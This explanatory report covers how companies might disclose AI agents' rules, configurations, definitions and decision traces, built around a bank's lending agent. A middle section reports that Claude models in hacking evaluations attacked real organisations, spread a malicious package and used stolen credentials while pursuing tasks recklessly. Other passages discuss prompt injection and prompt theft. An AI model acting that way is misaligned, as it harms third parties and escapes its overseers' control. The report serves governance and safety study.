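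How convincing this is depends on which part of the system applies the rules. The paper envisages both agents that interpret their own cards and separate gateways, programs between the agent and its tools. If the agent interprets the card, the rules are one more instruction to a language model, which an attacker may be able to override with a prompt injection. The experiments with fairness instructions also suggest that models do not follow such text reliably. A gateway that compares the amount with 20,000 is much harder to manipulate. It should take the amount from the application file, because a figure supplied by the model could be wrong. It also has to control every route to the loan records, or the agent could bypass it. Audits have a similar limit, since auditors cannot replay an action that the system did not log.

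The proposal is still at an early stage. The example cards pass the automatic checks, but the paper does not report how often a working agent breaks its rules. It also does not translate the cards into policy languages that existing enforcement software can run, such as Rego and Cedar, and leaves that for future work.

The payments card allows for imperfect enforcement. Under its target, up to 1% of payment attempts over 30 days can end in a policy violation. If an agent attempted 50,000 payments in that time, 500 violations would meet the target. A regulator would therefore learn more from the measured violation rate and the latest stress test than from the rules alone, so a governance disclosure should include all three.

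### A national register

Companies may never share their inventories and Policy Cards with outsiders. *The Rise of Agentic AI* (Atir, 2025), a June 2025 policy brief for Harvard's Belfer Center, proposed that the US government create a national register of agents in critical sectors such as healthcare, finance, transport and emergency response. The register would show which agents operate where, how autonomous they are and what controls apply to them. The brief argued that the government could start within three to six months under its existing powers. At the time, no federal agency had clear responsibility for agents, and nobody had a national overview of their use.

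The brief omits many of the details a register would need to work, including whether the bank or its vendor would file the entry, who could read it, and what would happen to a company that failed to register. An entry would have no direct consequences, but Atir describes the register as a foundation for other measures, including compulsory reports of failures and security breaches, and risk tiers that would determine which agents need audits.

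One good use would be to warn hospitals and banks if researchers found a serious flaw in a widely used agent. The government could look up which of them were running it. For this, each entry would need the model and software versions, which Atir does not list, and companies would have to update them promptly. As with lists of permissions, the most sensitive details should probably be kept from the public.

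The US government's experience with its own inventories suggests that many entries would be missing or wrong. Federal agencies have to list their uses of AI, most of which are simpler than agents. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found that only 5 of 20 inventories for fiscal year 2022 gave comprehensive information for every use. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

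The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, MeriTalk reports. Until 2023, its officials believed they had nothing to list. They drew up a list in 2024 but did not release it, blaming missing documentation and staff turnover, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Says SBA Did Not Consistently Report AI Use Cases* (2026).

Public lists can also legitimately leave out many uses of AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the US tax agency had 126 active uses in its inventory in June 2025, but 65 were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research and development, so the public could see at most 61.

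Companies may take more care over a register if they benefit from being on it. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, would create a registry of "trusted AI agents" at the Federal Trade Commission (*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that companies providing consumer agents would have to register before their agents could use the special interfaces of large online platforms. The Commission could remove companies that broke the rules. In July the bill was before a Senate committee. It concerns agents that shop or manage accounts for consumers, so it would not serve the same purpose as Atir's register, and it would probably not cover the bank's lending agent.

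In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) proposes a different incentive for registration. Basic registration would give an agent an identifier, and fuller registration would bring legal protections. At the highest tier, the agent's backers would post a surety bond, a financial guarantee that could pay for harm. Werbach argues that the system could sustain itself without a government mandate.

Registration can also identify who is behind an agent without publishing their name. A workshop proposal in AI Frontiers compares the identifier to a license plate. It would mean little to a stranger, but someone with a reason to ask could use an independent registry to trace the agent to the person or company responsible for it.

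Estonia is trying a register of people's personal agents. An "agent code" would link an agent to the person it acts for, and at first each person could register only one, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). The government approved the plan in November 2026, according to the business news article *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (2026). Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, had objected in October that the draft was incomplete and could be dangerous. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said that registration alone would not make an agent secure, and that agents would also need strong authentication and a way to sign, comparable to a national ID card.

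The same objection applies to a register for critical sectors, where an entry would not prove that the agent querying a credit bureau is the one the bank registered. A regulator could partly address this by requiring the bureau to accept queries only from registered agents that can prove their identity. The bank would then have a practical reason to keep its entry up to date.

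## Disclosing how the agent is configured

Two agents can run on the same model and have very different capabilities. *AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a research agent and an operations agent that both use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The research agent can search the web, and the operations agent can send emails if a person approves each one. The two share a memory, and the research agent can hand its task to the operations agent. If a user asks the research agent to look up some news and email it to Alice, text from an unknown web page may reach an agent that can send email.

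A configuration disclosure should give the agent's settings and the exact version of each part, including the harness. It should also explain how the parts connect and which networks and databases the agent can reach. A list of the parts (one model, two agents, two tools and a memory) would not show which agent can use which tool, what information passes between them or where a person has to give approval.

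### From software to models to agents

The usual format for such a list comes from software security. A software bill of materials lists the components of a program. Most programs contain code from many suppliers. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, a company can search its lists to find which programs contain it.

The US government published minimum contents for these lists in 2021. In July 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 other organisations replaced them with *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026). Under the new version, lists should give more detail on each component, and the list's author should state whether any missing information is unknown or deliberately withheld.

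In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) extended the idea to AI. Its voluntary guidance adds entries for each model's name, version, producer and training, for the datasets, and for the flow of data between components. The group also considered an entry for the system's autonomy, which would help people judge how much damage an attacker could do. It agreed that autonomy was relevant but decided against a separate entry, noting that countries may handle the matter differently. A complete G7 list for the lending agent could therefore omit that the agent decides alone on loans of up to 20,000 euros.

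The program AgentFlow reads an agent's source code and generates a bill of materials for the agent. Wang and colleagues ran it on 100 projects. It succeeded on 98 and recorded 2,295 components and 1,008 connections between them. A tool from the company Trusera listed 3,615 entries for the same projects, but these were mostly models and software packages and included no agents, prompts or connections. Cisco's tool found 22 connections, nearly all between an agent and its model.

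The connections can reveal routes by which untrusted text might reach a powerful tool. AgentFlow found such routes in 238 of 5,399 projects. The researchers checked 100 of its reports by hand and confirmed 73. They also checked 100 agents that had powerful tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found risks in nine.

The program works only on Python code written with one of five agent frameworks. It does not cover agents that employees build with low-code tools.

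### AgentRiskBOM and the Agent Bill of Materials

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) proposes a format that focuses on what an agent may do. The format refers to existing bills of materials for software and models, and adds ten groups of information about the agent. The right-hand column below gives invented entries for the lending agent.

| Group | What it records | The lending agent |
|---|---|---|
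| Identity | Owner, purpose, version, environment | Head of consumer lending; version 2.3; live system |
| Model | Provider, version, where it runs | Rented from the developer, which hosts it |
| Prompt and policy | Hash of the prompt, control over changes, trusted inputs | Only the lending team may change the prompt; application files count as untrusted |
| Tools | Source, permissions, side effects, risk | Three tools, of which one can write |
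| Memory and data | Sources, sensitivity, how long data stays | Credit histories; notes deleted after 90 days |
| Orchestration | Framework, maximum steps, network access | At most 20 steps; no web browsing |
| Autonomy and authority | Autonomy level, approvals, emergency stop | Decides alone up to 20,000 euros; the duty manager can stop it |
| Other agents | Delegation, shared memory | None |
| Audit | Logs of prompts, tool calls and approvals | Saves the model's input and every tool response |
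| Provenance | Who generated the file and when, signature | The vendor's release system; signed by the vendor |

Dutta and Moharir completed these files for 13 open-source agents, including AutoGPT and Cline, and all 13 passed an automatic format check. They then compared AgentRiskBOM with older formats on 16 kinds of information. It scored 14, against 1 for software lists, 1.5 for AI lists and 2 for machine-learning lists. The comparison was bound to favour AgentRiskBOM, because 13 of the 16 kinds, such as human approvals and the agent's autonomy, are missing from every older format.

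A second test used 52 risk scenarios in 14 categories to check whether each format had the fields a reviewer would need to notice the risk. AgentRiskBOM had them for every applicable category, compared with 10.5% for software lists and 20.9% for AI lists. The test examined the formats and did not include attacks on the agents.

In the most practical test, Dutta and Moharir altered the files in 33 ways, for example by adding a tool, removing an approval or switching off logging. Their comparison software found all 33 changes and classified each correctly. However, they had made every change in the files themselves. If a vendor gave a tool new permissions without updating the file, the software would not detect the change. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that their format depends on accurate declarations.

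The format also yields a risk score out of 100, based on the agent's autonomy, most powerful tool, data sensitivity, exposure to outside systems, memory and governance weaknesses. AutoGPT had the highest score, 71. A second formula with different weights ranked the agents in a fairly similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean an identical order). But the two formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "moderate" or "elevated", only 46% of the time. A bank could use the score to decide which agents to review first, but should not use it to pass or fail them.

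Chu proposes an Agent Bill of Materials (ABOM), which focuses on identifying an agent's exact parts. It requires the name and version of the model and of each tool and software package, and the origin and hash of the system prompt. It also has fields for each tool's hash and permissions. The model's hash, the hash of the agent's starting memory, and the date of each tool's last security review are optional. ABOM has no field for autonomy or human approval, so the bank would need another document for those.

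ABOM is still a concept. Chu supplies a machine-readable template, a program that checks files against it and 12 tests of that program, but no tool that generates an ABOM from a working agent. Chu also reports no trial on real agents. (Agent-BOM, with a hyphen, is a separate proposal for a graph that helps auditors reconstruct what an agent did.)

### Detecting changes with hashes

A cryptographic hash is a code that a computer calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, the method in Chu's proposal, always produces a code of 64 characters, whether the file is one line or a whole model. The same file always gives the same code, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

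To monitor a configuration, the bank can calculate a hash for each part and then one for the whole, H = h(h₁ ‖ h₂ ‖ … ‖ hₙ). Here h is the hash function, h₁ to hₙ are the hashes of the parts and ‖ means joining them end to end. If H is the same as last week, none of the files has changed. Otherwise, the bank can compare the hashes of the parts to find which ones changed.

Suppose the vendor sends the bank an update to the lending agent. The tool that records loan decisions uses a database that also holds customers' credit limits for cards and overdrafts. The update lets the tool change those limits as well. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

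| Part | Old hash | New hash | What the vendor changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 7c1e… | 90b4… | Corrected a spelling mistake |
| Credit bureau tool | 3fa2… | 3fa2… | Nothing |
| Loan records tool | b85d… | 1e6c… | Added permission to write to credit limits |
| Whole configuration | e407… | 52d9… | |

The spelling correction and the new permission look equally important in the hash columns, but the permission is dangerous because an applicant could hide an instruction in her documents, and the agent might then raise her credit limit. An ordinary bill of materials might not change at all, since the software packages and the model are the same. Dutta and Moharir call this kind of change "agentic authority drift".

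To find out whether a change matters, the bank has to compare the contents. AgentRiskBOM records the tool's permissions in a separate field, so software can detect that "loan decisions: write" has become "loan decisions: write; credit limits: write" and classify the change as an expansion of permissions. The bank can set its release process to block any such change until IT security approves it. Here, IT security should refuse and ask the vendor for a version without the added permission, because the agent's purpose does not include changing credit limits.

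Sorting changes automatically also spares staff from reviewing every trivial one, a routine that could lead them to approve updates without reading them. But this works poorly for prompts, because AgentRiskBOM stores only the prompt's hash. The hash would change if the vendor replaced "count freelance earnings" with "do not count freelance earnings", but it would also change if the vendor corrected a spelling mistake. Somebody at the bank therefore still has to read the old and new prompts side by side.

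Hashes can also help against tampering. In the Postmark incident, which Chu describes, a compromised tool server secretly copied an attacker on emails that agents sent. Chu recommends checking each tool's hash before the agent loads it. The check would not help if an attacker had taken over the vendor and the harmful version carried the vendor's genuine signature. It could also miss a tool that changes its description afterward.

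Some changes to what an agent can do don't alter any files, so comparing hashes won't reveal them. For example, a database administrator at the bank could give the loan records tool's account access to credit limits without changing the tool. To detect this, the bank has to test what the agent can do, for instance by trying to change a credit limit through the agent's account and confirming that the database refuses.

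### When the stated configuration is wrong

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) analyses four incidents that began with a false statement about a configuration. All four happened while Anthropic was testing how well its Claude models could hack. In each test, a model had to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

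Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that built the tests, knew about the misconfiguration, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. In another test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package during the hour or so it was available, and the model used stolen credentials to get into a security company's systems.

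In July, Anthropic found three of the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in August, among runs the first search had missed. An accurate record of which tests had internet access would have made this search much easier.

A bill of materials alone would probably not have prevented the incidents. It would have listed network access as "none", because everyone involved believed the machines had none, and its hash would have matched the approved version. Somebody needed to check whether the machines could reach the internet. Anthropic says that carefully checking all internet access paths beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

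It is less clear how much of the models' behaviour the false statement explains. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. It revised this view in September, and now thinks the models reasoned in a biased way about evidence that the internet was real and pursued their task recklessly.

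To test this, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the recorded runs and changed the information they were given. Opus 4.7 continued its attack significantly less often when there were clues that nobody had authorised it. Clearer signs that the environment was real made little difference to Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. So accurate information about the configuration would have restrained Opus 4.7 more than Mythos 5. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the test machines had been offline as intended.

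Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as its only layer of defence. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the configuration before every evaluation and to monitor runs as they happen. It also wants prompts to express limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts ("You do not have internet access"), because the instruction still applies if the machine turns out to be online, which would make the factual statement false.

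A bank could make a similar mistake in its stress tests. If someone connected the test copy of the lending agent to the live loan records, the agent would approve real loans for people who do not exist. Before each round of tests, the bank should try to reach the live records from the test system and confirm that the attempt fails.

### Model updates that the bank cannot see

The bank rents its model from a developer and sends text to it over the internet. It has no access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so it cannot calculate their hash. If the developer replaced the model but kept the same name, the bank's own hashes would all still match.

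Anthropic's tests suggest that a small update can substantially change a model's behavior. In a simulated hacking exercise that could not be solved within the rules, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic announced that update under a new version number. Whether such an update made the model better or worse, a bank that received it without notice would not know that its earlier test results were out of date.

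Chu suggests that developers issue a certificate linking a model's name to a specific version of the service, much as a website's security certificate links its address to a cryptographic key. The bank could check the certificate without seeing the weights, but would have to trust the developer not to change the model behind it. Other online software presents the same difficulty. CISA notes that it changes so often that sending customers a new bill of materials each time could overwhelm both suppliers and customers.

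In the meantime, the bank can ask for a fixed model version and advance notice of updates in its contract. It can also run the same few hundred invented applications every week and compare the refusal rates. The model's answers vary somewhat by chance, so the bank should look for changes larger than those between repeated runs of the same version. A difference that large would give the bank a reason to ask the developer what had changed, though it would not identify the cause.

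### Should companies publish the configuration?

The main objection to disclosing these details is that they would help attackers and competitors. A fraudster who knew that no loan officer reviews applications for up to 20,000 euros could apply for 19,000. If he also knew the name of the tool that writes to the loan records, he could mention it in a prompt injection. A rival bank could copy a lending policy that had taken years to develop.

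A system prompt is a poor place for secrets. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP, a non-profit software security group, advises developers not to treat the prompt as secret or as a security control, and to keep passwords out of it. As Dutta and Moharir point out, researchers have shown that attackers can steal prompts from real applications. A bank whose security depends on a secret prompt is therefore at risk even if it doesn't publish the prompt.

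This is a good argument for removing passwords from prompts, but a weaker one for publishing everything else. A fraudster benefits from knowing the 20,000-euro threshold even if the software enforces it perfectly. Publication would also save attackers the effort of extracting the prompt. OWASP's advice does not address the bank's commercial interest in its lending policy.

The more convincing reply is that the bank can disclose its configuration without making all of it public. CISA allows access controls on bills of materials, provided that authorised parties can still share the information with one another. Dutta and Moharir designed AgentRiskBOM so that companies need not reveal raw prompts or confidential documents. The bank could give its regulator a hash of the prompt when the agent goes into service. If a dispute arose a year later, an auditor could ask for the prompt, hash it and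 compare the two hashes, which would show whether the bank had substituted a more favourable version. This works well for long texts, but anyone who had the hash of a short one, such as an approval limit, could discover the limit by hashing every round number up to 100,000. The bank could prevent this by adding secret random characters before calculating the hash.

It would be sensible for the bank to publish the lending agent's model and version, the kinds of data and tools the agent uses, and the main lending criteria in plain words. The bank would also give the regulator and auditors the full prompt, exact permissions, thresholds and fraud checks. The public version should follow CISA's rule on missing entries and mark what the bank has withheld. Otherwise, an applicant could not tell whether the bank has any fraud checks, and would not know to ask why it withheld them.

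## Disclosing the concepts and definitions the agent works with

A complete record of the lending agent's configuration can still leave out what the bank means by "income". Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose debt payments exceed 35% of income. A loan applicant pays 960 euros a month on existing debts and earns 2,400 in wages and 800 delivering food through an app. If only wages count as income, his ratio is 960 / 2,400 = 40% and the agent refuses him, but if his delivery earnings also count, it is 960 / 3,200 = 30% and he passes.

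Neither definition is obviously wrong. Platform earnings can stop suddenly, so a cautious lender might count only part of them. The man would pass if the bank counted at least 343 of the 800 euros. But he cannot argue for this, or send proof of three years' steady earnings, unless he knows that the definition is the problem. If the bank tells him only that he has too much debt relative to his income, he may spend months paying off debts instead.

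### What an ontology is

An ontology sets out the agent's concepts as classes, relations and rules.

| Part | What it states | In the lending agent's ontology |
|---|---|---|
| Classes | What kinds of things exist | Applicant, debt, wage payment, platform payment, loan |
| Relations | How they connect | An applicant *receives* a wage payment and *owes* a debt |
| Rules | What must hold | Monthly income is the sum of the wage payments received that month. An approved loan requires a debt ratio of at most 35% |

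The agent can record the man's platform payments, even though no rule adds them to his income. If its ontology had no class for them, his file might look as if he had never earned the money.

An agent can use an ontology at several points in its work. When it reads a bank statement, it sorts each entry into one of the ontology's classes. When it chooses a tool, the ontology can limit its options, for example by allowing credit bureau queries about applicants but not about their employers. The harness can calculate the debt ratio and check it against the rule before saving a decision.

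*Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems* (Luong Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a commercial platform with more than 650 agents. The platform puts definitions into the agents' prompts and uses the ontology to filter their tools, but does not yet check their answers against it. An agent on the platform can therefore receive the right definition of income and still give an answer that contradicts it.

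### Concepts that no document lists

A language model also learns a concept of income from its training text. This concept is spread across billions of parameters, and nobody can read it directly. If the system prompt only instructs the model to compare debts with income, the model might count delivery earnings in one application and ignore them in the next. The bank could test this by submitting the same file several times with the 800 euros labelled as wages, platform work or freelance fees. The results would show how the model tends to behave, but the bank would still have no definition to give the applicant.

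Putting a definition in the prompt helps, but less reliably than one might expect. Luong Tuan and Sanyal tested three models on 50 business tasks in five industries, for 1,800 runs. Their main model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored an average of 0.58 without background information, 0.77 with a structured ontology, and 0.83 with a few plain paragraphs from the same source. The difference between the ontology and the paragraphs was not statistically significant.

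The ontology made answers about some familiar terms worse. For "combined ratio", a standard measure of an insurer's costs relative to its premiums, the score fell from 0.81 to 0.50. Luong Tuan and Sanyal suspect the added material crowds out what the model already knows. Whatever the cause, the presence of a definition in the prompt is weak evidence that the agent applies it.

### What a disclosure would contain

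AgentRiskBOM, the most detailed of the configuration formats, has no group for definitions, so the bank would need a separate document. It should cover every term that can change a decision. An entry for income might look like this:

| Item | Entry for "monthly income" |
|---|---|
| Definition | Average monthly wages after tax over the last three months |
| Sources | The bank's lending policy for the definition; payslips and bank statements for the figures |
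| Version | 3.1, in force since 1 March 2026. Version 3.0 also counted half of freelance earnings |
| Known exclusions | Platform work, freelance fees, rent from lodgers |
| Approved by | Head of consumer lending, 12 February 2026 |
| How the agent applies it | The model finds the payments; ordinary software adds them up and calculates the ratio |

The exclusions are the most useful entry for applicants, because readers easily overlook what a definition leaves out. The bank should also estimate how many applicants each exclusion affects, to help regulators decide whether to test it for bias.

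The approval entry may show that nobody made the decision deliberately. For example, a programmer at the vendor might have counted only wages because payslips are easier to read than app statements. The version matters in disputes because a freelancer the agent refused in April might have passed under the version used in February.

### What Agentic Redux proves

If an ontology is precise enough, software can enforce its rules and mathematicians can prove properties of the resulting system. Sterling (2026), in *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies*, does both with a design called Agentic Redux. In the method for building such systems, Ontology-First Agent Design, a human expert first describes the field using Basic Formal Ontology, a standard set of general categories. A language model then looks for features that call for Agentic Redux, such as a limit that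 several agents share, and converts the ontology into code, deriving each agent's role and the rules that must always hold. The expert runs the system and clarifies the ontology where necessary.

The agents cannot change records themselves. Each one sees only the data it needs and submits proposed changes to a "meta-agent", which is a fixed checklist rather than a language model. The meta-agent works out what the records would look like after each change and checks the result against every rule. It approves the change if all the rules hold, and otherwise rejects it or refers it to a human.

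Sterling illustrates the benefit with two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One wants to spend $45,000 and the other $60,000. Each purchase fits within the budget on its own, but two agents that cannot see each other's plans might both go ahead and spend a total of $105,000. In Agentic Redux, the meta-agent considers one proposal at a time and rejects whichever comes second.

The main theorem is that if the records satisfy all the rules at the start, they satisfy them in every state the system can reach. The proof is by induction. Only an approved proposal can change the records, and the meta-agent approves a proposal only if the resulting records satisfy every rule. The records therefore satisfy the rules even if the agents make things up or are misled by a prompt injection. Another theorem is that every decision adds exactly one permanent entry to the log.

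These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The rules express what people actually want. The system will faithfully enforce a badly written one.
- Any human who decides referred cases also respects the rules. Sterling's design lets that person override them.
- The software matches the mathematical model. Sterling expects bugs in practice and recommends additional monitoring.

Sterling applied the design to two fields and published working code for both, but gave no figures on how either system performs in real use. One system coordinates the disclosure of security flaws under nine rules, one of which forbids publishing details until a fix is out or an agreed deadline has passed. The other determines whether Arizona's public health insurance programme, AHCCCS, will pay for a patient's drug tests.

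For the bank, the theorem could guarantee that the agent never approves a loan with a debt ratio above 35%. The agent would still refuse the man with the delivery job every time under the wages-only definition. It could also mistakenly refuse an applicant with a ratio of 20%, unless the bank added a rule against refusing people for excessive debt when their ratio is within the limit.

### OaK and ontologies that a model writes

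Writing an ontology by hand takes experts a long time. *Toward Effective and Reliable LLM Agents via Dynamic Ontology* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes OaK, short for "ontology-as-a-kernel", which automates the work. A language model drafts the classes and relations from sample tasks, and a logic program checks the draft for contradictions. The model then sorts the task's data into those classes and writes functions for searching and calculating with them. An agent attempts the tasks, a second model reviews its mistakes and proposes repairs, and the cycle repeats up to five times. OaK then freezes the ontology and the functions, and the agent can reach the data only through them.

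OaK had the best overall score on all three of the benchmarks in the study. These are the results with the model DeepSeek-v4-flash:

| Benchmark | OaK | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (trips that must meet many conditions) | 55.9% | 51.5% |
| CRMArenaPro (customer records), business customers | 78.4% | 66.4% |
| CRMArenaPro, individual customers | 75.2% | 67.3% |
| ToolQA (questions that require several tools) | 64.6% | 55.0% |

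One of OaK's early errors closely resembles the income problem. Its class for hotels included the price and room type but not the minimum stay or maximum number of guests, so the agent could choose a cheap hotel that would not accept the travellers. The logic program could not have detected this, because an ontology can be incomplete without containing a contradiction. Adding the two missing fields did not solve the problem, because the search function still did not use them and had to be fixed separately. A bank could similarly publish a corrected definition of income while its software kept using the old one.

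OaK's repairs also depend on having a reliable way to score the results. If a bank used its past lending decisions as the correct answers, and those decisions had ignored platform work, the scoring would not favor repairs that started counting it. OaK doesn't require anyone to approve an ontology before the agent uses it, so a bank would need to add an approval step.

### How far a proof reaches

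The payments in a loan application are not labelled by type, so somebody, usually the model, has to decide whether 412 euros from a delivery company is a wage, a platform payment or a refund. If the model classifies the man's platform payments as wages, his ratio comes out at 30% and the agent approves the loan. The formal check would not detect the error, because the figures it received satisfy every rule.

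An experiment in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. A model extracted the facts from each request, and a logic program applied the policy's rules. The three larger models got 94% to 100% of airline baggage fees right this way, but at most 38% when they received the policy as text and answered directly. A small model got only 61% right with the logic program. In one tax case it misread $29,314 as $29,114, and the $200 error changed the final answer by $1,956.

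Small error rates also add up. If a decision depends on 20 facts and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it will get all 20 right in only about 82% of cases, assuming the errors are independent.

Errors can also arise when rules are translated into formal logic. On income tax, all four models in the same experiment scored 31%, which suggests that the main fault lay in the formal tax rules that another model had written. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) used 100 tax cases that a logic program solves easily when people have encoded the rules and facts by hand. When OpenAI's o3 did the encoding, the program answered 75 cases correctly and 15 incorrectly, and failed to answer the other 10.

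Some sentences have more than one correct translation. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) reports that human audits of collections of such translations found that up to 48% of sentences had more than one legitimate reading. Suppose the lending policy accepts "income from employment or self-employment lasting at least two years". The two years might apply to both kinds of work or only to self-employment. Clark and Katz's software can check whether a formula matches a legitimate reading, but someone at the bank has to choose the reading the bank intended, and the disclosure should record that choice.

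Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, tested whether agents still violate a written policy when software enforces a formal version of it. The software checks each of an agent's tool calls, and they used the proof checker Lean to verify that it applies the formal policy correctly. In simulated customer service, unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade, and guarded agents made none. However, an AI judge found violations of the written policy in 5.6% of the guarded conversations, compared with 9.7% of the unguarded ones. The judge makes mistakes, but it also checked requirements that the formal policy left out.

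A bank that advertises a proof should therefore disclose which parts of its policy the proof covers and how often the model misreads documents. For each figure, the agent could store the line of the payslip or bank statement it came from, so a loan officer can check the figure in seconds.

### When two agents use the same word differently

Suppose the bank also has a fraud agent, which defines income as all the money a customer receives. It finds 3,200 euros a month going into the man's account, but the lending agent has recorded his income as 2,400. The fraud agent reports a possible false statement, although the man declared both jobs and each agent followed its own definition. An auditor who read either agent's log alone would find no error.

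*Semantic Modeling for World-Centered Architectures* (Mantsivoda and Gavrilina, 2026) argues that agents in the same organisation should work from one shared, explicit model of its people, records and rules, because separate models may drift apart. The paper says this suits banks and hospitals, where the concepts are well defined and change slowly, but not self-driving cars, which have to make sense of unfamiliar scenes. It offers no experiment to support the argument. A bad definition in the shared model would also reach every agent at once.

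An easier option is to give the two quantities different names, such as "wage income" and "total receipts", and to require agents to send the name and version of the definition with each figure. This would have prevented the false fraud report. It also works between companies, which are unlikely to agree on a single ontology.

Agents can also agree on a definition and still hold different versions of a fact. In Sterling's drug-testing example, a patient who has been abstinent for over 90 days can have three detailed laboratory tests in 90 days. His detailed test on 23 March is negative. On 26 March a quick screening test detects opioids, so his clinic orders another detailed test. The insurer will not pay for it, because the positive screening has moved him into a category that allows only one detailed test every seven days. A billing agent using the old category would expect payment. Figures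 that agents exchange should therefore carry a date as well.

### Does disclosing an ontology help?

There is very little evidence that showing an agent's ontology to an applicant or a regulator leads to better decisions. The results of OaK and *AgentOnto* (2026) show only that an agent can perform better when it uses an ontology. AgentOnto, a data-analysis system, was right 87.5% of the time, against 55.0% for the best alternative. Even checking agents' answers against an ontology is rare in research on combining language models with structured knowledge, according to *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026).

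The closest evidence concerns computer access policies, the rules for who may open which files or services. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) gave people readable summaries of what such policies allow. Accuracy in reviewing policy changes, the hardest part of the task, rose from 39% to 93%. This suggests that readable definitions could help an auditor notice that version 3.1 had stopped counting freelance earnings. The study is much weaker evidence that they would help loan applicants, who have less training and cannot change the policy.

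The case for disclosure therefore rests mostly on examples like the man with the delivery job, where the definition determines the outcome and is easy to publish. A bank could test the idea by giving a random half of refused applicants the definition of income and its exclusions. It would then compare how many in each half ask for a review and how many of those reviews overturn the refusal.

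## Recording what the agent did

The bank's rules, settings and definitions describe how the lending agent should work. To find out why the agent refused a particular person, somebody has to read the trace of that decision. A trace is the ordered record of an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and approvals during one task. The bank's log contains the traces of all the agent's tasks.

### The life of a trace

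At the start of a task, the harness should record who assigned it, which application it concerns, and which versions of the model, prompt, tools and rules are in use. The bank may have replaced several of these versions by the time someone complains.

The agent then begins making tool calls. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight things about each one:

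- the action that the model proposed
- the automatic checks on it, and their results
- any human approval
- the action that actually ran
- its effects, including errors
- the documents and earlier results that the agent relied on
- the software versions
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

The proposed and actual actions need separate fields because the harness may block or change what the model asked for.

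For a human approval, the trace should include who gave it, when, and what the person saw on the screen. The approval should also be recorded in a system that the agent cannot write to. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a fictional firm that claims a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email, the agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server that issues permissions had no approval for that recipient and attachment, so the email broke the firm's policy. Likewise, when an officer approves a loan of 25,000 euros, the record should show approval of that amount for that applicant.

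When the run ends, the harness records the result and whether the task finished, failed or stopped early. If the applicant later complains, the resulting review belongs in the same trace.

Experts disagree about whether to save the model's written reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises developers to log it, including plans the agent rejected. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because it varies between models, it can contain private information, and the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. The reasoning may also be inaccurate, so it cannot replace a record of what the agent read and did.

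### A trace of one refusal

Suppose the woman who wanted 12,000 euros applied on 10 February 2026, when the bank still counted half of freelance earnings as income. She earned 5,000 euros a month freelancing, so the bank checked whether her debt payments exceeded 35% of 2,500 euros.

| Entry | Time | Event | Details in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:05 | Start | Loan officer M. Weber released the file. Agent version 2.3, income definition 3.0 |
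| 2 | 10:02:07 | Open the file | 12,000 euros requested; freelance earnings of 5,000 a month |
| 3 | 10:02:11 | Query the credit bureau | Permission check passed. Bureau returned 14 pages (full copy saved) |
| 4 | 10:02:12 | Shorten the report | Harness kept pages 1 to 9 |
| 5 | 10:02:19 | Calculate the ratio | Debts of 950 a month, including 310 for a car loan. 950 / 2,500 = 38% |
| 6 | 10:02:21 | Check the decision | Refusal. Amount under 20,000, so no approval needed |
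| 7 | 10:02:22 | Write to the loan records | Database confirmed the entry |
| 8 | 10:02:23 | End | Completed. Reason given: too much debt relative to income |
| 9 | 13 February, 11:40 | Review after a complaint | Weber read all 14 pages and approved the loan. Page 11: car loan repaid in November |

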